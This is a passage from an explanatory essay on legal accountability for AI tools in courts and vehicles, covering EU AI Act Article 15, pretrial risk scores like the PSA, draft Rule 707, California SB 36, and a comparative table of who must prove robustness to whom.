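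Under the EU AI Act, high-risk systems include those that help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. A pretrial risk score would probably count. A fixed table of points like the PSA's might not, because the Act doesn't treat rules written entirely by people as AI, but the PSA's points came from a statistical model, so lawyers could argue either way. Since February 2025 the Act has also banned predictions that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. It still allows tools that support a human assessment based on verifiable facts about criminal activity.

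For most justice tools, the developer checks its own compliance before sale and keeps documents that regulators can inspect. No outside body has to approve the system first, so a developer could declare a scoring system whose workings are secret to be robust even if no independent expert had ever tested it against attacks.

The EU already has separate rules for approving vehicles, so Article 15 doesn't apply to cars directly. Instead, the European Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components.

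Amendments made in 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk justice tools from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, so Article 15 doesn't yet bind any developer of a court tool. The date for AI in regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2, 2028.

### Vague duties and costly ones

Article 15 doesn't define an "appropriate" level of robustness, and "acceptably safe" isn't much clearer. Developers therefore can't be sure they have done enough, and a lax one can claim that almost any level is appropriate. European standards bodies are writing technical standards to fill in the details, but their work ran late, which was one reason for the postponement.

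Defenders of broad duties can reply that exact numbers also mislead. A law that required an AUC of 0.70 would have approved the PSA in both New Mexico's First and Thirteenth Districts, though the same PSA score apparently meant different risks in each. A required level of robust accuracy against faint changes to a picture might not protect against stickers. It seems better to make developers commit to specific, public claims for each use, as a safety case does, and let others try to refute them. But this works only if an independent reviewer has the power to reject weak arguments. The AI Act provides no such reviewer for justice tools, which is a more serious flaw than its vague wording.

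National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports the other common complaint about Rule 707, that it would favour the rich by forcing parties to hire expensive experts. The complaint is fair for a poor defendant who wants to offer AI evidence. It is weaker when the prosecution offers the evidence, because without the rule the defendant has to pay for an expert to attack it. Public validation of a widely used system would also reduce costs, since the results can be used in every case that involves the system.

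Small counties have a similar problem with local validation, because they may have few usable cases. SB 36 lets them use data from a similar place, but that is a rather weak substitute when results vary as much as they did between Pennington and McLean counties.

Article 15 requires only measures suited to the risks, and these need not be inside the classifier. A car could check signs against a map, and a court could log every change to a defendant's record. The article therefore does not require adversarial training, which might make a system less safe because image models that resist adversarial examples make more mistakes on ordinary pictures.

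### Who has to prove what

"Before" and "after" in the table refer to the first use of the tool or vehicle, except in the rows about court hearings.

| Regime | Who must show what | To whom | When | Deliberate attack covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 36 | Pretrial agencies: how accurate and how biased their tool is | The public and the Judicial Council | After, at least every three years | No |
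| *Loomis*, Wisconsin | Defendants: that a score is wrong or the judge misused it | The sentencing or appeal court | At or after sentencing | No |
| *Kowalczyk*, California | Prosecutors: that the case fits a no-bail category | The judge | Before detention | No |
| Draft federal Rule 707 | The party offering AI output: that it is reliable | The trial judge | Before the jury sees it | Not directly; a separate draft covers deepfakes |
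| US vehicle standards | Manufacturers: that the car meets equipment and performance standards | Themselves, then NHTSA if it asks | Certified before, checked after | No |
| US recalls | Manufacturers: that they have reported and fixed known safety defects | NHTSA | After | Only if a weakness counts as a defect |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | The company responsible: that the car drives safely and legally | The government | Before, with duties afterwards | Not named in the main test |
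| UN automated driving regulation | Manufacturers: a safety case, test results and sound safety management | The approval authority | Before, with reports afterwards | Mainly through Regulation 155 |
| UL 4600, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Companies that adopt them: that they have found and controlled hazards | Assessors, often independent | Before and after | Mostly left to security standards |
| UN Regulation 155 | Manufacturers: that they manage cyber threats | The approval authority | Before, with duties afterwards | Yes for hacking, unclear for stickers |
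| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Developers of high-risk systems: appropriate accuracy, robustness and security | Usually themselves, with documents for regulators | Before, from December 2027 for justice tools | Yes, including adversarial examples |
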